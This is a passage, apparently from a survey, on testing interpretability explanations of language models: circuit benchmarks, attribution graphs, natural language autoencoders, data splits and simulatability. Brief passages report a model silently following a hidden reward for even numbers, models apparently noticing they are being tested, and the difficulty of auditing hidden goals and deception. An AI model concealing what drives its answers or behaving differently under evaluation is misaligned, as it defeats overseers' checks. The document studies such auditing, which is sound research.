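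To score a circuit, the benchmark corrupts everything outside it and calculates how much of the full model's behaviour remains, using a formula of the same form as normalised recovery. It repeats this for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and calculates the average distance from perfect recovery, so lower scores are better. The best method overall uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection. It scored 0.02 on the name task with Qwen 2.5, compared with 0.72 for random circuits, and 0.22 on hard science questions with Llama 3.1, compared with 0.74 for random circuits.

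Patching each connection exactly did not always beat the estimate. On the name task with Qwen 2.5, exact patching scored 0.49. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because they ran exact patching, which is slower, on fewer examples. They also note that testing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together, as one would expect in a model with backups.

For variables, the benchmark mostly uses interchange intervention accuracy. Distributed alignment search did best, which is unsurprising because it trains on the same measure that later scores it, though on different data. It learns directions in the activations that behave like the proposed variable, and a search with too much freedom can match a causal model that the network doesn't implement. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into a large dictionary of features, with only a few active at a time.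 These features did no better than the model's raw activation values.

One of the benchmark's hypotheses is that models add by carrying the 1, as Claude claimed to do when it explained its answer to 36 + 59. The base problem, 17 + 25, needs a carry, and the source problem, 30 + 47, doesn't. Replacing the base's carry state with the source's should therefore change the answer from 42 to 32. The best accuracy in any layer of Llama 3.1 was 65%, and Gemma 2's results were at chance. The models may have no carry variable, or they may store it in a form that these methods can't find, so a failed search is weak evidence against an explanation. A failed swap would be stronger evidence if the explanation had named the particular state that was swapped.

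The variable tests also leave out inputs that the model answers incorrectly, and an auditor may need to explain exactly those answers.

### The Dallas case

The experiment in which Claude answered "Sacramento" comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025). They wanted to know whether Claude 3.5 Haiku infers Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas, or has memorised the answer. Their attribution graph, which maps how internal features contribute to one another and to the output, showed both steps. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of any intervention, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results.

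They began by suppressing one group of features at a time. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the features that prompt the model to say a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened the features that prompt the model to say a capital but barely affected the Texas features.

The researchers found the California features by running the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". They then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones on the original Dallas prompt.

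This is a good test because the two-step explanation predicts a specific wrong answer. If the researchers had only damaged the model, it could have given any answer, and a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would give no reason to expect Sacramento. The result doesn't rule out memorisation altogether, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the two-step route exists alongside a shortcut. They also had to activate the new features more strongly when those features did not represent a US state. The finding is not unique to Claude, since *ADAG* (2026) notes that an analysis of Llama 3.1 8B found very similar circuitry.

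These tests are still limited because the features come from a substitute model. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, explains that the substitute replaces parts of the original model with imitations that are easier to interpret. The substitute for Haiku had 30 million features. It takes its attention patterns from the original and fills the remaining gaps with correction terms that nobody can interpret. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are the successes.

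The intervention reduces this problem because the researchers changed the original model's activations and observed its actual answer. Šekrst and Geld accept that if the substitute misrepresented the original, the effects it predicted would tend not to appear. But they point out that the altered features still belong to the substitute, so the problem doesn't disappear. An auditor could report that changing certain directions in Claude's activations changed its answer as the two-step account predicts, but not that Claude itself has a distinct part for Texas.

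Some of the other agreement between the graph and the interventions is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that some early effects will match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

### Natural language autoencoders

Attribution graphs take a lot of human work for each prompt. A natural language autoencoder, the technique that Šekrst and Geld criticise, produces a readable account of an activation with much less work, but its training includes no equivalent of the Sacramento test.

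In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) made two networks from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, which the researchers measure as the fraction of variance explained, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. The Claude versions reached 0.6 to 0.8.

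This reward doesn't depend on whether the descriptions are true, or even readable. They are readable mainly because the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to imagine what a model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. A penalty then kept the verbaliser close to that style. In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text even as the reconstruction score rose.

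Šekrst and Geld use an imagined two-part description to show how a description can identify an activation without being true of it. One part lists words that make the state active, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". The other gives the state's supposed purpose, softening bad news. The reconstructor may be able to find the right activation from the listed words alone. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news would leave the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false claim, that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the rebuilt activation. Researchers could distinguish the two claims by intervening on the state, because the claims predict different behaviour.

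The example is idealised, and in practice the words describing a state's purpose may well affect the reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge this possibility but argue that such words raise the score by moving the rebuilt activation closer to the original, and that a false description can do the same.

The available evidence fits Šekrst and Geld's argument fairly well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims about the input text from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims harmed it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text harmed it more than deleting unrelated ones. The trends were noisy, and the experiment didn't cover claims about the model's reasoning. The reconstructor seems to rely somewhat more on true claims, but Šekrst and Geld point out that the same pattern would appear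 if it relied more on claims close to the subject of the text, whether or not they were true. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training while the reconstruction improved.

The Anthropic researchers don't treat reconstruction as proof either. They warn that the verbaliser makes false claims about the input at a substantial rate, and that it might infer things the activation doesn't contain. They advise readers to look for themes, give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring words, and confirm hypotheses by other means.

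The researchers also tested some descriptions by changing the model's internal states. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the line break suggested that it planned to rhyme this with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6.

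Because the edited description contained the word "mouse", the steering might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this objection. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the difference, odd answers became more common, and the effect was larger than with a random change. But the behaviour itself was fragile and did not seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

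Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which adding the difference puts the content of the edit into the model. The model might then respond as it would to a prompt announcing a penalty for even numbers. The weaker reading seems safer because the experiment shows that this kind of information can affect the choice, but not that the original state was a belief.

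The same disagreement arises over descriptions suggesting that a model suspects it is being tested. These descriptions appear more often in real evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often when researchers steer the model away from awareness of testing. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that only registered artificial-looking prompts could behave the same way. They add that the advice to confirm hypotheses by other means is hardest to follow for hidden goals and deception, because there is no known answer to check against in a production model.

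One proposal is for auditors to report the part of a description that identifies a state separately from the part that explains what the state does. They would treat the explanatory part as a hypothesis until it passed an intervention test. They would also report how often the checkable claims are false, and require more evidence when a mistake could cause serious harm.

For the intervention, they suggest editing the explanatory part and steering with the difference, as in the rhyme experiment. But their own objection applies here, since steering may just insert the content of the edit. One control is to add the same difference elsewhere in the text, where the explanation gives no reason to expect an effect. Lindsey and colleagues used a similar control in their earlier study of rhymes in Haiku. They steered at one position after another, and the rhyme changed only when they steered at the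 line break, where their graph had located the plan.

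## Why must prompts and interventions be held out?

Researchers usually find a circuit by searching through a very large number of possibilities. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, report roughly 10,000 connections between components in GPT-2 and a million in Llama 3.1 8B. In their main experiments, they scored every connection on 600 prompts and kept the top 5%. In any such search, some connections score well because of quirks of the particular prompts used. A circuit built from them can work on those prompts and fail on others, just as a model can overfit by memorising its training data.

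Suppose an analyst searches for the circuit behind the bank's refusals by patching activations between 200 refused and approved applications. In this sample, most applicants from poor postcodes happened to ask for large loans. The search may pick out components that respond to loan size, and the resulting circuit will look fine on these 200 applications but fail on new ones in which loan size and postcode are no longer correlated.

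Choosing between circuits creates a similar problem, because if the analyst runs the search 30 times and keeps the highest-scoring circuit, its score is partly luck. *MechRL* (2026), which trains AI agents to find circuits, adds that a circuit can score highly and still be an artefact of the reward the agent was maximising.

### What an auditor can hold out

An auditor can hold out four things, which the table lists from the weakest test to the strongest.

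| Held out | In the loan example | What a pass makes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | New applicants on the same form | The circuit fits accidents of the original applicants |
| Prompt templates or task variants | A form that asks for the postcode last instead of first | The circuit fits one layout or wording |
| Type of intervention | Average activations, when the search used activations from other applications | The circuit suits one kind of replacement |
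| Whole setting | A different loan product, with its own form, applicants and interventions | The explanation holds only where the analyst looked |

The tests are only roughly ordered by strength. A circuit could pass under a new type of intervention and still fail on a new form, so auditors need to run the weaker tests even when a circuit passes a stronger one. Running the tests separately also helps locate a fault, because a new setting changes everything at once and a failure there could have many causes.

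How much to hold out depends on the claim. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that if we want to explain only one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time, it is hard to see what more we could demand than a good causal account. But we usually want more than that. If a child seemed to have learned an algorithm and then failed on related problems, we would conclude that the original test had missed the competence we cared about. An auditor can check the claim that postcode drove one woman's refusal without new applicants, by using an intervention that the analyst didn't use. The broader claim that the model refuses people by postcode also covers applications that nobody has written yet, so the auditor needs to test it on new applicants.

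### Splitting the data

An auditor needs separate data for finding candidate circuits, choosing between them and testing the choice. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used 2,000 examples to build its circuits, 2,000 to select them and 1,000 for a sealed test set, which the researchers read once, after selection. They selected circuits whose accuracy was close to the full model's. All 96 chosen circuits came within 0.05 of that accuracy on the selection data, but five missed that margin on the sealed data.

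For the loan model, an auditor with four versions of the application form might divide the data like this:

| Set | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 600 applications on each of three forms | Find candidate circuits |
| Selection | 200 new applications on each of the same three forms | Choose the method, the circuit's size and the final circuit |
| Final test, familiar forms | 200 new applications on each of the same three forms | Score the chosen circuit once |
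| Final test, new form | 200 applications on the fourth form | Check that the circuit works on another layout |

She would run both final tests twice, once with the intervention used in discovery and once with a type of intervention that nobody had used to build or choose the circuit. To test a new setting, she would also need another loan product.

A careless split can leak information. If two versions of an application differ only in postcode, both belong in the same set, or the final test will contain near-copies of the discovery data. The activations that an intervention puts into the model also come from prompts, so those prompts need to be kept separate from the discovery data as well. If the auditor adjusts the circuit after seeing the final result, she has used the test set for selection and needs a new one. When a developer supplies an explanation without the prompts used to produce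 it, the safest course is to write new prompts.

### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

Careful splitting protects against luck, but it doesn't help if the score is a poor guide to which circuit is better. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary fidelity scores can favour the worse of two circuits. Four of their 14 tasks involved pretrained language models with published circuits, including the name task and Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 Small completes a range of years with a later year. The other ten used semi-synthetic models, whose mechanisms are known in advance. They compared only circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit would usually reproduce more of the model's behaviour.

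Each circuit received two scores:

- **Fidelity, F.** On 100 validation prompts, the researchers replaced the signals on all connections outside the circuit and compared the output probabilities with the intact model's. F is minus the average KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, so higher is better and 0 is perfect.
- **Held-out behaviour, Q.** On 100 separate test prompts, they took the signals outside the circuit from other prompts, which they call resampling. Q is the share of answers that match the intact model's, including its mistakes. For Greater-Than, it is the share of answers that give a later year.

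Call the circuit with the higher Q the better one, B, and the other the worse one, W. The fidelity score misranks the pair when

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B).

For example, B might match 97% of the model's answers and W only 94%, while B has an F of −0.30 and W has −0.20. A researcher who picked the higher F would choose W.

Geng and colleagues ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task, using 100 further prompts per run. On the four tasks with pretrained models, when both scores used resampling, each method produced a substantial share of misranked pairs.

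| Method | How it finds a circuit | Misranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-SP | Learns which connections to keep | 13.2% |
| EAP | Estimates each connection's effect from gradients | 15.9% |
| ACDC | Removes connections one at a time | 20.6% |
| EAP-IG | Averages gradients over several steps between two inputs | 24.4% |

Changing the formula for F made little difference to the rate. For the four methods combined, it was 18.0% with KL divergence, 16.4% with logit differences and 17.6% with probability differences.

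Most of these mistakes were small. Choosing the worse circuit lost a median of 0.67 percentage points, and it lost 5 points or more in only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs. The researchers ran each test prompt with three sets of replacement signals, so on a task with one answer per prompt, 0.67 points is two answers out of 300. Another 100 prompts might well reverse the order of circuits that close. I therefore take the rates mainly as evidence that fidelity scores can't reliably separate similar circuits, though the scores are occasionally higher for a much worse circuit.

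The type of intervention mattered more. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made the candidate circuits by hand, replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of the components in a published circuit with others from outside it. On Greater-Than, F misranked 4.4% of pairs of edited circuits with resampled activations and 53.4% with zeros in their place, while Q stayed the same. With zeros, F was no better than chance at predicting which circuit had the higher Q, and in the pairs it misranked, the circuit it ranked higher was worse by an average of 25.5 points.

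Avoiding zeros wouldn't solve the problem. When the researchers compared the published circuit for the name task with edited versions, using average activations misranked 33.9% of pairs, compared with only 3.9% for zeros.

### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking partly to what they call context distortion. The components in a circuit still receive signals from outside it. When a test replaces those signals, the components compute under conditions that don't occur in the intact model. This disrupts some circuits more than others, for reasons unrelated to how well they describe the model. In the loan model, a component that responds to postcode might depend on an outside signal that sets the strength of its output. Replacing that signal with zero could suppress that output, and a circuit containing the component would score badly even though the component drives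 refusals in normal use.

To test this idea, the researchers selected 100 pairs that F misranked on both the validation and the test prompts, with a difference in Q of at least 0.5 points. They restored the intact model's signals on some of the connections outside the circuits and left the other replacements in place. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of connections to find ones that corrected the order on the validation prompts, then applied the same selections to the test prompts. In 96 of the 100 cases, at least one selection corrected the order on both. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the candidate groups of connections was enough.

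This is good evidence that the replaced signals can determine which circuit scores higher, but weaker evidence that context distortion explains misranking in general. The cases were not a random sample, each one had up to 50 chances to succeed, and there were no matched random controls. Many changes might reverse the order of two nearly tied circuits. A useful control would be to make similar restorations for correctly ranked pairs and count how often they made the ranking wrong.

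### What "worse" means

Q is itself measured under an intervention. A "worse" circuit in this study is one that matched fewer of the model's answers on 100 new prompts while the signals outside it were replaced with signals from other prompts. It isn't necessarily further from the model's real mechanism. If replacing signals can distort F, it can also distort Q, and a circuit that contains the true mechanism might score lower than one that lacks it but is less affected by resampling. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that matching a model's outputs doesn't establish that a circuit has recovered the model's mechanism.

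The jump from 4.4% to 53.4% therefore shows that which circuits look good depends on whether one uses zeros or resampling. Saying that the zeros are wrong requires a reason to trust resampling, and there is some. The known circuits in the ten semi-synthetic models had Q scores of 97% to 100%, and Q generally fell as the researchers replaced more of a circuit. But in one of those models, circuits with 84 of their 112 connections replaced still matched 90% of the answers on average. Many of the 112 connections may have little effect, but a high Q doesn't guarantee that a circuit contains most of the original one.

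For the four discovery methods, F and Q used the same kind of replacement, so the two scores could disagree only because they used different prompts or because F compares probabilities while Q compares answers. Context distortion may still contribute, for instance by changing the model's confidence without changing its answer, but the rates for these methods don't measure its effect.

Using at least two types of intervention helps here, as it does when an auditor changes the input. The auditor should also state which type determines what counts as "better" and treat small differences as ties.

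### Do circuits transfer between versions of a task?

Rai and colleagues tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another. They made 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, syntax or subject matter but not the task itself. For each variant, they had 600 prompts to find a circuit and 200 held-out prompts for testing. They compared variants in pairs on GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and counted a transfer as a failure only if fidelity fell by more than they would expect from sampling variation.

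| Result | Pairs of variants |
|---|---|
| Each circuit worked on the other variant | 43 |
| Only one of the two circuits worked on the other variant | 86 |
| Neither circuit worked on the other variant | 7 |
| Total | 136 |

The failures could be large. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model has to name the object in a given box. A circuit found in Qwen on questions about the first object had a fidelity of 0.93 on such questions (1 means the circuit fully reproduces the model's behaviour) and 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. But in a task about continuing repeated sequences, all nine pairs transferred in both directions, so changing the prompts doesn't always matter.

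Rai and colleagues take the failures as evidence that a model can use different mechanisms for the same task. That is plausible, especially for the seven pairs with no transfer. A one-way failure is harder to interpret, as they note, because one mechanism might include the other or the two might partly overlap. In either case, testing an explanation on one variant supports a claim only about that variant.

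Wu, Tonin and Cevher are more pessimistic in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026). They identified a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in which GPT-2 Small had to choose between singular and plural verbs. The prompt templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. They argue that a circuit that covers a whole task may be unattainable because nobody can test every possible template.

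Overlap is an indirect measure, though, and two circuits with little in common might both work. Rai and colleagues tested performance directly, and in 129 of their 136 pairs at least one circuit worked on the other variant. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components overlap even between unrelated tasks, so high overlap doesn't establish a shared algorithm. An auditor therefore learns more by running a circuit on a new template than by comparing its components with those of another circuit.

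Mixing the variants before splitting the data can hide the problem. Rai and colleagues showed this with two different tasks, addition and a boxes task. In Llama, the addition circuit had a fidelity of −0.17 on boxes, and the boxes circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an even mixture of the two scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The separate circuits, individually or together, contained 98% of its connections, although it looked like a single good explanation. Testing on held-out prompts from the same mixture would not have revealed this. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) similarly warns that an average score can hide failures on individual inputs.

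Auditors should therefore find circuits for each variant separately, test each circuit on the other variants, and report each score individually. If the variants aren't known in advance, Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which connections seem to matter for each one. Their grouping separated the two variants in all seven pairs with no transfer. For the other pairs, it did not consistently produce more distinct circuits than random grouping did.

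### Stability and transfer in CircuitKIT

Software exists for some of these checks. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, a library that finds circuits and runs six standard checks on them.

Its stability check repeats the search on different samples of prompts and measures the circuits' overlap as the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in either. Across six models and two tasks, with three samples each, the average overlap was between 0.80 and 0.92. These figures are high partly because each circuit kept 70% of the model's units. Two random selections of that size would have an overlap of about 0.54, since they would share 49% of the units and cover 91% between them. The samples also came from the same source, so a search that made the same mistake every time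 would still look stable.

The robustness check changes the prompts, for example by paraphrasing them or adding an irrelevant sentence. In a small Qwen model, paraphrasing the prompts did not change the score of a circuit for refusing harmful requests. The library rejected variants that changed the prompt's length, so this test covered only a narrow range of rewording.

Two other checks show the effect of changing the intervention. One patches everything outside the circuit, and the other ablates it. The refusal circuit recovered 85% of the model's behaviour under patching. Under zero ablation it scored −2.61, meaning the isolated circuit leaned further towards compliance than the full model does on harmless requests. An auditor who reported only the patching result would have missed this.

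The generalisation check comes closest to testing a circuit in a new setting. It takes a circuit found on one task and scores it on a related one, such as a version of the name task with two sentences of context, or biology questions if the circuit was found on cybersecurity questions. The normalised transfer score is the circuit's fidelity on the new task divided by its fidelity on the original. A circuit with a fidelity of 0.30 on both tasks would get a perfect score of 1, so an auditor should publish both fidelities beside the ratio. None of the seven studies in the paper reports a result for this check.

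## Does the explanation predict behaviour on new inputs?

An auditor can test a circuit on new prompts by running it. A sentence such as "I refused the loan because of her income" can't be run, so the auditor can instead check whether reading it helps people predict the model's other decisions. Counterfactual simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers on counterfactuals, which are changed versions of the original input. The observer can be a person or another language model.

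1. The model answers an input, and the auditor obtains an explanation of the answer.
2. The auditor changes the input.
3. An observer sees the original input, the model's answer and the changed input, and predicts the model's new answer.
4. The observer predicts again, this time with the explanation.
5. The auditor runs the model on the changed input and marks both predictions.

In the loan example, an observer who has read the explanation "income" will probably predict approval if only the applicant's income rises. The model still refuses the loan, so the explanation has led the observer to a wrong prediction.

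### Normalised simulatability gain

The prediction without the explanation matters because many answers are easy to guess. Simulatability gain is the observer's accuracy with the explanation minus the accuracy without it. An observer who is already right 95% of the time can gain only five points, so Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

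NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, which means the observer makes 30% fewer mistakes. This is a net figure. In 100 predictions, for example, the explanations might have corrected 15 mistakes and caused six new ones. An NSG of 1 means the observer predicts perfectly with the explanations, 0 means accuracy did not change, and a negative value means it fell.

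Mayne and colleagues measured the NSG of self-explanations from 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The seven datasets contained questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave. For most datasets, the changed input was another real record that differed from the original in at most two features. The study used 7,000 pairs of inputs and five smaller language models as observers.

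On average, every model's explanations helped observers predict its behaviour. The NSG ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for a small Gemma 3 model. For Claude Opus 4.5, the observers' accuracy rose from 74.0% to 81.4%, an NSG of 28.4%. Even perfect explanations would score below 100%, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Qwen 3 32B scored 35.6%, and Mayne and colleagues estimate that the most it could score is 77.8%.

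The averages include some bad results. Across all models, the NSG was 42.8% on diabetes diagnosis but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. One Gemma 3 model scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, which means its explanations made its behaviour harder to predict.

### Would anyone's explanation do?

A sensible explanation might help an observer predict a model's behaviour even if it doesn't describe the model accurately. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations scored higher on NSG in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

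The advantage is consistent but small. In the Claude family, for example, the NSG was 30.2% with self-explanations and 28.0% with other models' explanations, so over 90% of the gain remained when the explanation came from another model. Most of the gain evidently doesn't depend on a model having special access to its own reasons. The explanations may still be accurate, since two models may weigh a patient's chest pain in much the same way, and an explanation from either would then be accurate for both.

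Some of the gain may come from correcting the observers' tendency to predict too many answer changes. When the model had kept its answer, one observer predicted a change 35.4% of the time without explanations and 18.2% with them. A useful control would be to tell the observers how often the model usually changes its answer and see how much of the gain remains.

Mayne and colleagues also found that in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men, although anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would drive on.

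The researchers call these explanations highly misleading, but the count includes errors that the observers might have made anyway, so the explanations may have caused only some of them. In an income-prediction task, changing someone's education made such an error about 60% more likely. Changing their race, sex or age, where one might suspect a model of hiding prejudice, made little difference.

### Which changes should the auditor test?

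A poor choice of counterfactuals can make a good explanation look useless or a false one look good. If the auditor changes only the loan applicant's phone number, every observer will predict another refusal, so no explanation can improve the prediction. If she changes too much, the observer needs knowledge that the explanation was never meant to supply. Mayne and colleagues take an example from earlier work, in which a model explains its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. To predict whether the model will then say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the observer must know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. In Mayne and colleagues' own data, NSG fell as they allowed more features to change.

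Using real records avoids absurd inputs, such as medically impossible patients, but real records also preserve the correlations that make false explanations look true. Suppose the bank's model decides by postcode alone:

| Change to the refused application | Prediction from "income" | Prediction from "postcode" | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| New phone number | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
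| Higher income and richer postcode | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Higher income only | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| Richer postcode only | Refuse | Approve | Approve |

The explanations predict different outcomes only for the last two changes. If most of the bank's records resemble the first two rows, an observer who believes the false explanation will still predict well. An auditor therefore needs to include changes for which the explanation and its most credible alternatives predict different outcomes, even if such applicants are rare.

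The results also depend on how the auditor alters the question. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared seven ways of altering yes/no questions, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding background facts. Explanations raised a weaker language model's accuracy in predicting the answers by about 0.31 on average and a stronger one's by about 0.15, and the two models gained most from different kinds of change. When facts were added, the stronger model had little room to improve because it already predicted 62.7% of the answers correctly without an explanation, compared with 40.5% for the weaker model.

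### Who makes the predictions?

Explanations helped people much less. Hong and Roth asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers, and their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% when they saw its explanations. That is an NSG of about 5%, or roughly 14 more correct predictions out of 700. The volunteers' average confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One volunteer abandoned a correct first guess after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this case to show how a persuasive detail can mislead a reader.

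The volunteers and a language-model observer made the same prediction only about 60% of the time. If both had guessed at random, they would have agreed about half the time. A high score with language-model observers is therefore weak evidence that an explanation will help a loan officer.

Language models can also ignore the explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how a text classifier would label new texts. The classifier had labelled half of these texts wrongly, so a language model that always chose the correct label would score 0.5. On several datasets, language models that had seen only the label names scored above 0.7, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any information about the classifier. Adding explanations changed few predictions.

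Replacing the label names with codes such as "Class_1" keeps the observer from simply solving the task. But Poché and colleagues found that the best-scoring explanations were then ones that merely named the hidden label, for example by linking a code to the word "surgeon". They recommend adding an explanation of this kind as a baseline, testing more of the classifier's mistakes, and using several observers. Subtracting the score without explanations, as NSG does, removes credit for what the observer already knew but not for leaked answers, and a gain near zero may only mean that the observer ignored a good explanation.

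### Putting attributions into words

Because the test needs only something an observer can read, it can compare explanations of different kinds. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth turned feature attributions into sentences and compared them with self-explanations. Three language models answered questions about short passages, and another language model predicted their answers to a different question about the same passage. The gains are in percentage points of exactly correct predictions:

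| Explanation | Gain across the three models |
|---|---|
| The most important sentence in the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The most important single word or word part | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| The top attribution, rewritten fluently by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Self-explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |

Fluent rewriting added little, which suggests that the observer needed information rather than better wording. Much of the gain from chain of thought came from information about the passage. Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points when the observer was predicting Llama and by an average of 18.2 points when it was predicting the other two models. In one example, the follow-up question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the chain of thought already includes the fact that the passage never mentions such an office. An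 observer could use that to predict the answer of almost any competent model.

### CHIVE: testing explanations of odd behaviour

Questions with two answers and a handful of features are unusually tidy. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE to study odd behaviour in more ordinary use. It has four stages:

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
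2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour and writes a yes/no question that detects it in a single answer.
3. **Investigate.** An AI agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways. After each edit, it collects 30 new answers and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. **Verify.** A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained code containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 answers, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in 1 of 30 answers. The original names had apparently led it to treat the numbers as limits.

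Karvonen and colleagues base their claims on the measured effects of the agent's edits rather than assuming that its explanations are right. Each claim states that a particular edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the edit changed the frequency by at least 50 points and false if it changed it by at most 15. They leave out the cases in between so that random variation doesn't decide the label. The false claims are still plausible, since each comes from an edit that the agent thought worth trying.

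They then tested whether tools that read activations help an observer tell true claims from false ones. The observer, a strong language model, read the conversation and the claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, it could also query one tool up to five times. Activation oracles are models trained to answer questions about activations, natural language autoencoders describe activations in English, and sparse autoencoders list the active features. The score is the probability that the observer rates a random true claim above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. These are the results for Gemma 3 27B on 1,294 claims:

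| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any observer, and two of them made Gemini much worse. The results held for a second model, for a larger set of unfiltered claims, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings.

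The main reason seems to be that the tools' output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but rarely connected them as cause and effect. For the natural language autoencoder, a judge model found an explicit causal statement for only three of 479 true claims, or 0.6%. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but the observer could already get nearly all of that information from the conversation.

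Some output misled the observer. Gemma once looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned, because the name was a default setting in an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the observer wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

Models' own explanations didn't help on these claims either, unless the researchers had trained the models to explain themselves. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from Mayne and colleagues' because the tasks differ. A patient's record has a few labelled features to mention, while a long conversation has many possible causes.

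Anyone who can query the model could make the edit and see what happens, so the researchers treat the test as a proxy for harder questions, such as whether a model's unspoken suspicion of being tested changed its behaviour. Nobody knows the best possible score, since some effects may be unpredictable without running the experiment. The observers could read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. The negative result therefore doesn't cover patching or steering. It doesn't cover circuits either, because all three tools read activations.

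### Why the same tools do better in auditing games

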